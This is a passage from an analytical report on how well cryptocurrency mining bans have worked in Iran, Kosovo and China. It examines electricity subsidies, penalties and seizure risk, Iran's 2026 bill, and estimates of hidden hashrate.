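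Allahdad said that the 2,000 MW used by miners was 15 to 20% of the gap between supply and demand, which implies a gap of 10,000 to 13,000 MW. Comparing miners with the shortage makes them look more important, but it is legitimate because blackouts depend on the gap. By his figures, at least 80% of the shortage would remain if every miner stopped.

Parliament's energy commission gave other causes for the blackouts in its July 2021 report, *گزارش كميسيون انرژي به مجلس شوراي اسلامي درخصوص خاموشي هاي اخير*: the failure to add generating capacity, wasteful consumption and prices set by state decree. Sykes adds a drop in hydropower and growth in manufacturing. The commission reported that power stations could deliver at most 56,000 MW in the preceding weeks, while demand had reached 66,000 MW. Licensed miners were using 209 MW when the summer ban began, about 2% of that gap, so shutting them down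 could do little to close it.

Hidden miners made more difference. The commission reported that agreements with industry had saved 4,000 to 6,000 MW and that blackouts had saved about as much. If hidden miners used about 1,200 MW, removing all of them could have cut the blackouts by 20 to 30%. That gives a government good reason to look for them during a hot week, though it would still have to ration electricity after finding them.

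Tavanir estimates that consumers pay only a tenth of what their power costs to produce. The low price encourages everyone to use more electricity and makes hidden mining profitable. Raising prices would address both problems, but it would also raise bills for millions of households that have never mined.

Politicians have also exaggerated how much electricity miners use. Hadi Sefidmou, who heads a government programme on mining, said in 2025 that producing one bitcoin on old machines could take as much electricity as 440 households use in a year. By December 2026 the comparison had changed. Tabnak's *خطونشان مجلس برای استخراج رمزارز* (2026) quotes Osman Salari, spokesman for parliament's legal committee, as saying that mining equipment used as much electricity in an hour as 440 homes in Tehran. By Sefidmou's figures, 440 households draw about 114 kW on average, nearly 35 times as much as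 one example machine.

### The gain and the risk from one machine

The example machine runs all year on 28,908 kWh. At the hashprice of early August 2026 it earns $1,270 in that time, and at the hashprice of the end of the month $1,579. The owner's result, before the cost of the machine, depends on which tariff he pays:

| Tariff per kWh | Yearly bill | Result at early-August hashprice | Result at end-August hashprice |
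|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent, subsidised | $289 | $981 | $1,290 |
| 2 cents, subsidised in 2019 | $578 | $692 | $1,001 |
| 6 cents, estimated export price | $1,734 | −$465 | −$155 |
| 8 cents, average licensed tariff of 2020 | $2,313 | −$1,043 | −$734 |

The export price is a 2019 estimate, and the one-cent tariff is an assumption, though a plausible one because the rial has fallen so far. Salehi's 2019 conversions imply about 118,000 rials to the dollar, and Iran International's figures for July 2025 imply about 870,000. A subsidised tariff became cheaper in dollars unless officials raised it more than sevenfold in rials.

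A hidden miner who pays one cent per kilowatt-hour is $1,445 a year better off than a licensed miner who runs the same machine and pays six cents, whatever the price of bitcoin. The licensed miner must also comply with the shutdowns. He could buy a machine that is twice as efficient and make about $805 a year at the early-August hashprice, but that is still less than the hidden miner makes with the old machine on subsidised power.

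Iran International reported in early 2025 that the law allowed confiscation of a hidden miner's machine and a fine of up to three times its value. With the maximum fine, the owner of a $500 machine would lose $2,000. If the police catch him in one year out of ten, he loses an average of $200 a year and still keeps most of his profit. The chance of seizure would have to reach about 49% a year to cancel his gain of $981.

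The actual chance of seizure was probably much lower. The 2026 police figures imply about 22,700 seizures a year, and Beklou's estimate implies roughly 406,000 illegal machines, so the average chance is 5.6% a year. At that rate, the average machine would run for about 18 years before the police found it, and its owner needs only 186 days to earn back its price. If Tavanir really seized 80,000 machines a year, the chance was about 20%, still less than half of what the old fine required.

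These are averages over mines of very different sizes. A site with 100 machines in a weak part of the grid is much more likely to be inspected than one machine in a flat. The owner of the single machine therefore faces a smaller risk than the average, and is also the one who could not have obtained a licence.

### The bill of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, 185 of the 238 members present in parliament voted for the outline of a bill against unauthorised mining, with seven against and four abstaining. Parliament then approved the bill's first article. Iranian state television said parliament had made this use of energy an offence "after several years", according to the Russian news agency Prime's *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026).

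The article, which IRIB's *استخراج غیرمجاز رمزارز* (2026) prints in full, applies to anyone who uses electricity, gas or liquid fuel for mining without authorisation. It applies whether or not the miner has a legal connection, so paying the household bill is no defence. Because it includes gas and liquid fuel, it also covers miners who run their own generators.

A first offender would pay for all the energy at the export tariff, plus a fine of two to four times that amount. He would also have to compensate for any damage and would lose his machines, and officials would cut off his power for three to six months. For a repeat offence, the fine would rise to three to five times the energy cost, and a court could impose a prison sentence instead of the fine or in addition to it. Head Topics' *تصویب مجازاتهای سنگین حبس و جریمه برای استخراج غیرمجاز رمزارز* (2026), a summary of a newspaper report,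 gives the prison term as more than six months to two years.

The new fine depends on electricity use instead of the value of the machine, which makes a large difference for cheap old equipment. If officials caught the example miner after a year, the electricity would cost him $1,734 and the fine would be between $3,469 and $6,938:

| Penalty for a first offence | Loss if caught after a year | Yearly chance of seizure that cancels a $981 gain |
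|---|---|---|
| Confiscation alone | $500 | More than 100% |
| Confiscation and the earlier maximum fine | $2,000 | 49% |
| Bill of 2026, lowest fine | $5,703 | 17% |
| Bill of 2026, highest fine | $9,172 | 11% |

These figures leave out compensation, disconnection and any credit for what he had already paid for subsidised power. They suggest that the bill could deter the average miner if the authorities seized a fifth of all hidden machines each year, but not at the 5.6% implied by the police figures. Whether the new penalty is large enough therefore depends on which of the inconsistent seizure totals is right and on whether the courts collect the fines.

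The bill also covers miners who bypass the meter and so leave no record of their electricity use. Officials would charge them for at least one year's use, calculated from the number and power of their machines, and for more if officials could prove a longer period. A miner who had started a week earlier would therefore owe as much as one who had started a year earlier with the same machines, but inspectors would no longer need to establish when the mining began.

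A factory, farm or shop where someone mined would pay the export tariff for six months after reconnection. Officials would suspend its operating licence for six months after a second offence and revoke it after further offences. Owners who did not know about the mining would be exempt from these penalties. This exemption protects honest landlords, but it also gives landlords a reason not to check closely what their tenants are doing.

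Parliament approved the article before finishing the rest of the bill. IRIB's *معاون وزیر نیرو* (2026) reports that the deputy energy minister hoped the bill would be completed and promulgated, and that he described the existing penalties as purely financial. That contradicts an earlier announcement in ForkLog's *Iran Tightens Penalties for Illegal Cryptocurrency Mining*, which said that the authorities had already introduced prison sentences for repeat offenders.

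The article would also require telecommunications companies to give the energy and oil ministries the data they need to identify miners, within privacy rules. Officials could then compare electricity use with network traffic. A mine that connects by satellite would not appear in those companies' records, and some miners already have the equipment. ILNA's *کشف و ضبط مرکز غیرمجاز استخراج رمز ارز در یکی از مراکز تجاری در تهران* reports that officials found 110 mining machines and a Starlink satellite internet terminal in a wartime raid on a commercial unit in Tehran.

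## Kosovo: a ban where the state had limited reach

Miners in northern Kosovo paid nothing for electricity, while hidden miners in Iran bought it at subsidised prices. RFE/RL's *Used To Free Electricity, Kosovo's Bitcoin Miners Are Now Facing Difficult Times* reported that people in four mostly Serb municipalities, North Mitrovica, Leposavic, Zvecan and Zubin Potok, had not paid for power since 1999, the year of the Kosovo war. Many of them do not recognise Kosovo, which declared independence from Serbia in 2008. Kosovo's government in Pristina put the cost of their unpaid electricity at about 12 million euros a year. When the government banned mining, it had to enforce the ban in a region where no electricity company sent bills.

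### The legal act and its date

The power shortage behind the ban worsened in December 2021, when Kosovo's largest coal-fired power station broke down, according to *Kosovo Police confiscate over 300 crypto mining rigs amid energy crisis* (Shawdagor, 2022). The government began cutting customers' power on 22 December and two days later imposed emergency measures for up to 60 days.

Reports give three dates for the ban. Prishtina Insight's *Kosovo Intensifies Hunt for Banned Crypto-Mining Machinery* (2022) gives 29 December 2021. bne IntelliNews' *Kosovo bans cryptocurrency mining to tackle power shortages* says the economy minister, Artane Rizvanolli, announced it on 4 January 2022. The correct date for the legal act is 31 December 2021, when the Ministry of Economy published her decision in *The Ministry of Economy signs an agreement for financial support to Trepça* (2021). Most of that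 notice was about money for state companies, which may be why the ban attracted little attention until she announced it again four days later.

The decision prohibited mining throughout Kosovo and obliged "all relevant institutions" to find the sites and stop them. It followed the advice of a technical committee. Periskopi's *The economy ministry prohibits the production of cryptova peaces* lists the committee's members, who included the energy regulator, the grid companies, the electricity supplier and the interior ministry. The committee therefore included both the bodies with electricity data and the ministry with police.

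Lawyers doubted that the minister had the power to ban mining. Arber Jashari, a legal expert, told Prishtina Insight that the government could restrict electricity use but had no law on which to base a ban. Parliament had expected to pass a cryptocurrency law by the end of 2021 but had not. While it was preparing that law, the lawmaker Kusari Lila said that the authorities had no legal basis for stopping even miners who used electricity illegally, according to Periskopi's *The Assembly begins the initiative for crypto-valuta law*.

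It is also unclear how long the ban lasted. The 60-day emergency would have ended in late February 2022, but the government said, in a reply that appears in Periskopi's *The production of a krypovalute consumes electricity as much as 19 homes*, that the ban would continue until a further decision repealed it. On 1 August 2022, the government approved new emergency measures that again banned the use of electricity for mining. These would run for 60 days once parliament approved them, and parliament could extend them to 180 days, according to the Ministry of Economy's *The government approves emergency measures in energy supply* (2022). Either the first ban had lapsed by then or officials wanted a firmer basis for it. Parliament passed a permanent law only in October 2024, and that law allows mining under certain conditions.

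### The raids

Police began seizing machines two days after the public announcement:

| Date | Place | Equipment seized |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2022 | South Mitrovica | 67 machines |
| 8 January 2022 | Leposavic, in the north | 272 Antminers (Bitcoin ASICs) |
| 8 January 2022 | Pristina area | 39 machines, 35 of them running |
| 8–9 January 2022 | Vushtrri | 6 machines |
| 9 January 2022 | A vehicle near Drenas | 116 graphics cards, 17 processor boards and other parts |
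| 14 April 2023 | Zubin Potok, in the north | 174 machines |
| 16 April 2023 | Northern Kosovo | 20 machines |

RFE/RL put the total at nearly 430 devices by 12 January, more than the 384 machines in the first four rows. The 2023 date for the last two seizures is an inference. bne IntelliNews gives only the day and month, but it quotes Rizvanolli accusing Serbia of blocking an energy roadmap agreed in 2022. Residents of the north were receiving bills under that roadmap by April 2024, so the raids must have taken place in between, in 2023. Even a full 180-day extension of the August 2022 measures would probably have expired by then, and it is unclear from Rizvanolli's announcement which rule the police were enforcing.

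According to Shawdagor, police in Leposavic found 147 Antminer S9i machines and 125 of the slightly older S9. Their combined rated speed is 3.74 PH/s. Machines of this type draw about 1.35 kW each, or 0.37 MW for the whole site. Finance Minister Hekuran Murati gave a similar figure of 300,000 kWh a month, an average of 0.42 MW, and fans could easily account for the difference. The example machines used earlier would produce the same hashrate with 34 units and less than a third of the electricity.

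The seizure made almost no difference to the national shortage. The Energy Regulatory Office's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives a peak load of 1,472 MW for that year and total demand of 6,611 GWh, an average of about 750 MW. It describes demand as broadly stable since 2011. Even by Murati's figure, the Leposavic machines used 0.03% of the peak and less than 0.06% of the average. To cut average demand by 1%, police would have had to seize about 5,000 such machines, 18 times as many as they took in Leposavic.

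The financial saving was more substantial. Murati estimated that the electricity cost 60,000 to 120,000 euros a month at import prices, which were then 20 to 40 cents per kilowatt-hour. The rest of the country covered this cost because miners in the north paid none of it.

Officials' later claims are harder to accept. After the Zubin Potok raids, Rizvanolli's adviser Edita Pozhegu said that confiscating mining equipment in the north had saved the state about 2 million euros a year. At the regulator's average market price for 2023, 129 euros per megawatt-hour, that would buy about 15,500 MWh, enough to supply a constant 1.8 MW for a year. If the 194 machines seized in those two raids used all of it, each would draw about 9 kW, nearly three times as much as the example machine. Her figure would be more plausible if it also covered the machines seized in earlier raids.

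### What the miners earned

A miner in North Mitrovica whom RFE/RL called Dragan kept his machines on his balcony. He earned up to 2,000 euros a month, about five times the average income, and paid nothing for electricity. He said an investment of 3,000 to 4,000 euros brought in about 300 euros a month, enough to recover the money in 10 to 13 months.

Dragan stopped mining when the raids began. His equipment was worth 20,000 to 30,000 euros, and pausing for the 60 days of the emergency would cost him at most about 4,000. Stopping was the better choice if he thought the police had more than a 13 to 20% chance of finding him in that time. A short ban with a few well-publicised raids can deter people like him even when the real risk of being caught is low. But he still had the machines and the free electricity, so he could start again whenever the police lost interest.

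Free power mattered less to miners who used graphics cards. In a Reuters report carried by Gadgets 360 (2022), a miner with 40 of them said he paid about 170 euros a month for electricity and made about 2,400 in profit. Electricity took only 7% of his revenue. At four times the price he would still have kept nearly 1,900 euros, so a normal electricity bill would not have stopped him in January 2022. If he was mining Ethereum, he lost that income when it stopped using proof of work later that year.

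Other owners had reason to feel unfairly treated. Ardian Alaj, co-owner of a cryptocurrency exchange in Pristina, told RFE/RL that people had imported their machines legally and paid about 29.5% in customs duties and value-added tax. Granit Kadolli, a miner, said some had borrowed to buy them. RFE/RL also found sellers still advertising new mining machines online, including 100 Antminers, the day after the announcement.

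### Policing without meters or consent

Ferat Shala, who chaired parliament's economy committee, said most cryptocurrency activity was in the Serb-run north. Prishtina Insight's *Kosovo's Energy Crisis Halts Cryptocurrency Production* (2022) described people there renting out attics, basements, garages and whole houses to miners. These landlords did not pay for electricity, so they had little reason to report a tenant who used too much.

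The authorities also lacked the electricity data that might have led them to these houses. The distribution company, KEDS, took part in the raid near Pristina that found 39 machines, but in the north nobody was billing customers, so a mine did not produce an unusual bill. Comparing the electricity fed into a northern line with the amount sold was of little use either. Nearly all of it was already missing from the company's sales, so an extra 0.4 MW of mining would have been hard to notice.

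National figures suggest how large this gap was. The regulator reports that losses in the distribution network fell from 1,288 GWh in 2023 to 974 GWh in 2024, which it attributes to the start of billing in the north. Billing can't explain the whole drop of 314 GWh, because the new supplier billed only 207 GWh. Less mining in the north might account for some of the difference, but so might repairs and better meters elsewhere in Kosovo.

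Police could still enter the north, and the two largest seizures took place there. In Leposavic they worked with customs officers and arrested one person. But any operation by Pristina's police in a Serb town could look like pressure on Serbs, whatever its purpose. After the Zubin Potok raids, Rizvanolli felt it necessary to say that the issue was the rule of law, not ethnic tension. She also said that unpaid bills encouraged illegal mining, and blamed Serbia for preventing Kosovo from collecting payment.

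### After billing began

Kosovo and Serbia agreed in 2013 to settle the north's electricity supply, but did not agree on how to implement this until 2022. According to Periskopi's *Mystery bills*, the Serbian-owned company Elektrosever took responsibility for the north's consumption in January 2024. Euronews Albania's *Distribution of electricity bills starts in northern Kosovo* reported that the company began distributing bills on 29 February, with a fixed minimum payment of 21.60 euros. In *Kosovo Unplugged*, RFE/RL expected billing to hurt the region's miners.

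It should have done so if people had paid for what they used. One of the Leposavic machines uses about 32 kWh a day, which would cost 2.39 euros at Kosovo's average household price for 2024, 7.39 euro cents per kilowatt-hour. At the hashprice of August 2026, it earns between 44 and 54 US cents a day, so it would lose money at any electricity price above about 1.7 US cents per kilowatt-hour.

Consumption in the north did not fall between the first and second years of billing, however. The second year's figures come from Energy Regulatory Office's *Annual Report 2025* (2026):

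| Northern municipalities | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity consumed (MWh) | 274,575 | 275,350 |
| Electricity billed (MWh) | 207,297 | 168,977 |
| Not billed (MWh) | 67,278 | 106,373 |
| Share not billed | 25% | 39% |

Few customers paid the bills they received. Periskopi's *Residents in the north spent over 8m euros in electricity* reported that in the first seven months of 2024 people in the north used about 8 million euros' worth of electricity and paid about 600,000 euros, or 7.5%. In April 2024 the head of the regulator told Prishtina Insight that a quarter of households had agreed to sign contracts and that he hoped most of the others soon would. By the end of the year only 6,286 of the supplier's 24,312 customers had contracts, still about a quarter. In October 2024 Elektrosever was warning debtors that they had 15 days to pay before it cut them off, according to Periskopi's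 *Serbian citizens in the north go to warnings of power cuts* (2024).

Elektrosever estimated some bills instead of reading the meter, so even customers who paid did not always pay for the electricity they used. A miner with an estimated bill can add another machine without paying more. Of the 8,522 complaints the company received in 2024, 88% concerned inaccurate readings or billing.

Kosovo therefore hasn't yet tested whether charging for electricity stops more mining than raids do. Most miners in the north could apparently keep using electricity without paying. No published figure separates mining from other consumption, and the regulator's annual totals for the north begin only in 2024, so they can't show whether miners stopped before or just after the first bills arrived. Unbilled electricity averaged 12 MW in 2025, enough for about 9,000 machines like those from Leposavic, but that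 figure also includes energy lost as heat in the cables and ordinary theft. A better test would compare monthly consumption in the same streets before and after Elektrosever disconnected customers who had not paid.

### From a ban to a condition on supply

The permanent law, the Assembly of the Republic of Kosovo's *Law No. 08/L-295 on Crypto-Assets* (2024), came into force in December 2024. In effect, it replaces the ban with two conditions. Miners need a licence from the central bank, and they may use only electricity that they buy at the market price on the liberalised market or generate themselves from renewable sources.

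At that price, little legal mining would be profitable. The market price averaged 12.3 euro cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, so the example machine would cost about 9.70 euros a day to run, more than twice what it earned in August 2026. Even a machine twice as efficient would lose money. Someone with their own solar panels could mine legally for less, but the machine would sit idle at night unless they also bought batteries or electricity at the market price.

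The penalties are light compared with what miners have earned. An individual who mines without a licence faces a fine of 500 to 1,500 euros, less than Dragan made in a good month, and a company faces 5,000 to 20,000 euros. The law's list of fines does not include confiscation, although miners who use the wrong kind of supply can also be penalised under the rules on illegal electricity use. Inspectors would have to establish who was supplying a miner before they could apply those rules in the north, but three quarters of Elektrosever's customers had no contract at the end of 2024.

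## How much mining survived China's ban

In mid-2026, five years after the power cuts, China still had about an eighth of the world's Bitcoin hashrate, according to the mining company Luxor. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance put its share at 46% in April 2021, just before the crackdown. Both figures are estimates, since hidden miners don't report themselves. Cambridge used data from mining pools, while Luxor uses a mixture of commercial data and judgement.

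### How Cambridge maps mining

Each partner pool groups its miners' network addresses by country, adds up each country's hashrate, and sends Cambridge's researchers only the totals, so the researchers never see a miner's address. Some pools also divide their Chinese and American figures by province or state. The researchers then combine the pools' data. Four pools have contributed (BTC.com, Poolin, ViaBTC and Foundry), and at any one time they have covered 32 to 38% of the world's hashrate.

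The method's two main assumptions are that an IP address shows where the machines are and that the partner pools' customers resemble those of other pools. The first fails whenever a miner connects through a proxy or a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the miner's real address. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance noticed this problem in one pool's data for Zhejiang and redistributed that hashrate among other Chinese provinces.

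The researchers could not correct the map for other countries in the same way. In January 2022, Germany appeared to have 3.06% of world hashrate and Ireland 1.97%, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either. If they were right, the map had put about 5% of the world's mining in the wrong countries, not counting any less obvious errors.

Luxor's analysts raise another objection in *2024 Year in Review* (Farahani, Harper and colleagues, 2025). They say the pools record where customers log in to view their accounts, which may be far from their machines. Cambridge describes the addresses as those of mining operators connecting to the pools' servers, which leaves it unclear whether they locate machines or account logins. If Luxor is right, the map may overstate mining in China after the ban, because an owner in Shenzhen who had moved his machines to Kazakhstan could still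 be counted as mining in China.

The second assumption is also doubtful. Most of the partner pools were originally based in China, so Chinese miners may be over-represented among their customers. Cambridge argues that the pools' low fees also attracted many foreign miners, and that the pools had servers around the world.

### Why the zero was partly false

Total hashrate fell to 57.47 EH/s on 27 June 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Analysts estimate this total from how quickly miners find blocks at the current difficulty, without using IP addresses. Miners can use a proxy to hide their country, but their machines still add to the total, so a fall this large means that many machines had stopped.

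The 27 June low also limits how much mining could still have been running in China. American miners averaged 26.18 EH/s that month. If they were near that level on the day of the low, only about 31 EH/s remained for China and all other countries, including Russia, Kazakhstan and Canada. China alone probably had around 70 EH/s before the ban.

In the pool data, China then disappeared completely. Its reported hashrate was effectively zero in July and August, but in September it jumped to 30.47 EH/s, or 22.29% of the world total, second only to the United States. In January 2022 its share was 21.11%. Dividing the published hashrates by the published shares gives the approximate world totals, and the rest of the table follows from them:

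| Month | World total (EH/s) | Reported in China | Reported elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 120.7 | About 0 | 120.7 |
| September 2021 | 136.7 | 30.5 | 106.2 |
| January 2022 | 187.6 | 39.6 | 148.0 |

Because Chinese miners would have needed more than a month to find or build enough hidden sites, Cambridge thought that many had probably never stopped, or had soon restarted, and had used foreign proxies while the risk seemed highest. Later they became confident enough to use proxies inside China, which still hid their sites but showed that they were in the country.

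The totals support the explanation that miners in China had been hiding behind foreign addresses. Between August and September, reported hashrate outside China fell by 14.5 EH/s. That many machines abroad are unlikely to have stopped, because Kazakhstan's hashrate was rising and the American industry was expanding quickly. If mining outside China did not shrink, at least 14.5 of the 30.5 EH/s that appeared in China in September had been running under foreign addresses in August. The other 16 EH/s could have been new, restarted or hidden in the same way.

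Some of the August hashrate reported in Russia may have been Chinese too, which could partly explain why Russia's figure fell from 13.56 EH/s that month to 8.74 EH/s in January. The fall surprised the researchers, who had expected Chinese miners to move there. They suggested that political risk had kept miners away.

Cambridge thinks masking distorts its map only moderately in normal times, because a distant proxy delays messages and so costs the miner money. But the cost seems too small to matter much to someone who might lose his machines. A miner who hears of each new block a fifth of a second late wastes about 0.03% of his work, or about a tenth of a cent a day for the example machine used throughout.

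The estimate that China had 21.11% of world hashrate in January 2022 could be too high or too low. The sample then covered 33% of world hashrate, so if no miner in any other pool was in China, the country's true share was only about 7%. But the sample may also have understated China's share. BTC.com, one of the three pools still providing data, had begun to withdraw from mainland China, which gave its remaining miners there a reason to hide their location. Another of the three, Foundry, has mainly North American customers, so China may have been underrepresented in the sample.

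The map can miss many hidden miners, as Iran's figures show. The country's reported hashrate fell from 3.75 EH/s in August 2021 to 0.23 EH/s in January 2022, during the second national shutdown. About 2,100 of the example machines could produce 0.23 EH/s, yet Iranian officials had already seized more than 220,000 machines and were still finding others. Licensed miners had stopped, and those who continued illegally had a strong incentive to use a foreign address.

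In early 2026, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin Mining Map* still had no data after January 2022.

### How Luxor makes its estimate

Estimates since then come mainly from Hashrate Index, the research division of Luxor. Luxor runs a mining pool, trades mining machines, and sells firmware, the software built into the machines. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes the method as a weighted blend of pool data, machine sales and firmware use. Farahani and colleagues say it also includes "best estimates".

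Luxor's estimate does not rely entirely on network addresses. A broker who sells machines to buyers in Xinjiang has some idea where they are going, even if their owners later connect through a proxy in Singapore. But Luxor has not explained how it weights its sources or how much of the Chinese figure is judgement, so outsiders cannot reproduce the estimate. Luxor's own mining pool mainly serves North America and probably sees few Chinese miners directly.

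| Luxor's estimate | China (EH/s) | Share of world hashrate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 110 | 13.75% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 125 | 13.8% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 145 | 14.1% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 125 | 11.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 120 | 12.0% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 115 | 12.2% |

Every Chinese hashrate in the table is a multiple of five. The 2024 share of 13.75% is 110 divided by a rounded world total of 800 EH/s, so the decimals don't indicate how accurate it is. Nobody outside Luxor could have shown that the late 2025 figure of 145 EH/s was wrong if the true figure had been 130 or 160.

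The table also shows that China's hashrate and its share of the world total have not moved together since. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) ranked China third in the world in late 2025, behind the United States and Russia. Chinese hashrate had risen by 16% in a quarter, but world hashrate had risen by about 14%, so China's share hardly changed. In 2026, Chinese hashrate fell from 125 to 115 EH/s, but China's share rose slightly because mining elsewhere shrank faster.

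*Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) attributes the latest decline in China's hashrate to enforcement in Xinjiang. It also attributes the worldwide decline to low mining revenue, which could be enough to explain China's decline too. In the most recent quarter, Chinese hashrate fell by about 4%, less than the 8% fall in the United States and the 6.3% fall worldwide. Enforcement better explains the change over the past year, when Chinese hashrate fell by 8% while US hashrate rose by 7%.

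Luxor's figures for Iran suggest how uncertain its estimates of hidden mining can be. It put Iranian hashrate at roughly 9 EH/s before American and Israeli strikes in February 2026 and about 2 EH/s afterwards. In late 2025 the head of Tehran's electricity distribution company counted more than 427,000 machines in the country. If both that count and the 9 EH/s estimate were right, the average machine delivered only about 21 TH/s, a fifth of the example machine's speed. Iranian miners do use old equipment, but one of the two estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

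### Survival measured three ways

The ban looks fairly effective when measured by share of world hashrate. China's share fell from 46% in April 2021 to 12.2% in the third quarter of 2026, a drop of nearly three quarters. The ban did not cause all of that drop, since China's share had been falling for 18 months before it.

China has more mining hashrate now than before the ban. Cambridge's figures imply a world total of about 149 EH/s in January 2021. If the total was similar in April, China's 46% share was about 69 EH/s, compared with 115 EH/s in 2026. Worldwide hashrate grew more than sixfold over the same period, as miners bought more and faster machines. If China had kept its 46% share, it would now have about 432 EH/s, so its actual hashrate is a little over a quarter of that.

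Mining in China probably uses less electricity than before the ban, but the drop was smaller than the fall in China's share of global mining. If machines there averaged 60 joules per terahash in 2021 and 25 in 2026, mining would have used about 4.1 gigawatts (GW) before the ban and 2.9 GW in 2026, a reduction of 30%. Both efficiency figures are guesses, but the machines certainly became more efficient.

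Which measure matters depends on what the ban was for. The September 2021 notice objected to mining's electricity use and carbon emissions, so gigawatts matter more than China's world ranking. Better hardware more than cancelled the effect of the closures on total computation, which would matter more if the aim were to limit computation itself.

### Why mining came back

Most reports place the revival in Xinjiang, which has more power than it can easily use or send elsewhere. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) cites several people in the machine trade who said brokers had shipped large batches of mining machines there during 2025. Much of the region, which covers about a sixth of China, is desert and mountain, and TheEnergyMag could not verify the sites. Luxor publishes no breakdown by province. Hashrate Index also mentions seasonal hydropower in Sichuan, nearby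 machine manufacturers, and Chinese operators' existing experience.

In November 2025 Reuters also pointed to spare capacity in data centres and rising Chinese sales at Canaan, a maker of mining machines. Sales are useful evidence because they don't depend on network addresses, but a Chinese buyer may export the machines. The February 2026 notice forbade manufacturers to sell mining machines within China, which suggests that the government also thought domestic sales were significant.

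Local tolerance may matter more than any of these. According to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown*, officials in remote parts of Xinjiang seem to have left miners alone as long as they kept a low profile. *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025), a report for the mining news site Blockspace, describes favouritism towards people close to the Communist Party. Neither report supports its claim with documents, but tolerance would explain how so much equipment ran for so long.

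If they are right, much of the surviving mining was not hard to find. Many of the survivors were small, scattered and often off the grid, as Cambridge described them in 2022, but the network sweeps of 2021 suggest that such sites contributed little hashrate. If the 109,000 active addresses that Qihoo 360 counted nationwide had averaged the same hashrate as those in Jiangsu, they would have produced a total of about 0.24 EH/s, less than 1% of what Cambridge reported for China in September 2021.

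That comparison is rough, because Jiangsu was never a major mining province and a single address can belong to a hall with thousands of machines. But such halls must account for most of the difference, because producing 115 EH/s would take more than a million machines at 110 TH/s each, and few of those can be in flats and college offices. Electricity suppliers know their largest customers, so a big mine on the grid probably survives because someone has decided not to report it or not to act.

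### The Xinjiang shutdown of December 2025

Inspections in Xinjiang in mid-December 2025 led to claims that the authorities had shut down most of this revived industry. Jack Kong, a former co-chairman of Canaan who now runs the chipmaker Nano Labs, wrote on social media that the network had lost about 100 EH/s in a day and that at least 400,000 machines in China had been turned off. That loss would be more than two thirds of China's total hashrate as estimated by Luxor.

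Other people in the industry seemed to confirm the claim. An anonymous source told Harper that about 100 EH/s was going offline for an extended inspection ordered by the central government. Kevin Zhang, a former executive at Foundry, thought as many as 500,000 machines might have stopped. Harper estimated the shutdown involved 1.3 to 1.63 GW and noted that the network's seven-day average hashrate had fallen from 1,125 to 1,062 EH/s.

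These figures are hard to reconcile. For 400,000 machines to deliver 100 EH/s, each would have to produce 250 TH/s. Harper's power range works out to 3.25 kW per machine for 400,000 to 500,000 machines, and he based it on the Antminer S19, an older model similar to the example machine. At 110 TH/s each, 400,000 machines would deliver only 44 EH/s. To deliver 100 EH/s on 1.3 GW, they would have to use 13 joules per terahash, which is better than the 14 to 17 that Philpot's second-quarter update gives for modern hardware.

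A one-day fall in estimated total hashrate is also weak evidence that machines went offline. Miners find blocks at random, so a day with few blocks can look like a day with fewer machines. Lopp's *Hunting the Real Bitcoin Network Hashrate* compared estimates from block counts with the hashrate that pools reported and found that one-day estimates were off by 6.7% on average, or 75 EH/s in a network of 1,125 EH/s. When an analyst compares two days, both estimates contain errors, so luck alone typically produces a difference of about 100 EH/s.

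Seven-day averages are more accurate, with an average error of 3.8% in Lopp's data. Harper cites a drop of 5.6%, so the decline was probably real. Some of it may have been outside China, since the average covers the whole world.

TheEnergyMag avoided the problem of luck by using the hashrate each pool reported. It found that the largest falls on Monday 15 December were at Foundry and Luxor, two pools that mainly serve North America. Foundry lost about 180 EH/s within hours, and the two together lost about 200 EH/s. A cold spell had raised demand for electricity in parts of the United States, and miners there had cut their use.

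Five large pools of Chinese origin (Antpool, F2Pool, ViaBTC, SpiderPool and Binance Pool) together lost about 100 EH/s. This matches Kong's number, but these pools have customers worldwide. ViaBTC has many in Russia, and some American mines linked to Bitmain connect to Antpool. The whole 100 EH/s could have come from Xinjiang only if none of the pools' customers elsewhere cut back during the American cold spell.

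The recovery is stronger evidence against a long shutdown on that scale. By 17 December the pools' combined hashrate was about 20 EH/s below its level before the fall. A day later Foundry and Luxor were above their earlier levels, and Antpool and F2Pool were down by a few EH/s. SpiderPool was still about 20 EH/s lower, which TheEnergyMag considered the most realistic sign of closures in Xinjiang.

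Even this is an inference, since SpiderPool does not publish where its customers are and could have lost some to a competitor. Luxor also reduced its estimate for China by 20 EH/s, from 145 to 125, which gives the inference some support, though Luxor may have used the same pool data. Philpot's first-quarter update still repeats the figure of 400,000 machines. If those machines accounted for the whole 20 EH/s, each delivered only 50 TH/s, less than half the speed of the example machine.

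A larger shutdown could have happened for a day or two. Harper's sources said many miners had voluntarily turned off their machines after officials began investigating operators who advertised their sites on social media. TheEnergyMag thinks some may have done so during the inspections and restarted when the inspectors left. Pool data from a few days later would not show such a brief shutdown. The best estimate of the lasting loss is therefore about 20 EH/s, and 100 EH/s is at most an upper limit on the temporary loss.

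Miners of other currencies may have suffered more. The hashrate of Litecoin, which uses a different calculation, fell from 3.38 to 2.65 PH/s on the same Monday and had not recovered when TheEnergyMag published its analysis. Bitcoin's hashrate does not capture these losses. Xinjiang's electricity records, like the provincial data economists used to study the 2021 closures, could be used to better measure the inspections' effect on mining across all currencies.

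The inspections removed perhaps a seventh of Chinese Bitcoin hashrate, and most of the rest kept running. Philpot's second-quarter update concludes that enforcement and adaptation had reached an equilibrium, in which operators moved instead of leaving the industry. That is consistent with miners expecting inspections to be brief and occasional. An owner who turns off his machines for three days loses less than 1% of a year's revenue, much less than he would lose if the authorities confiscated them.

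### An official who protected mining

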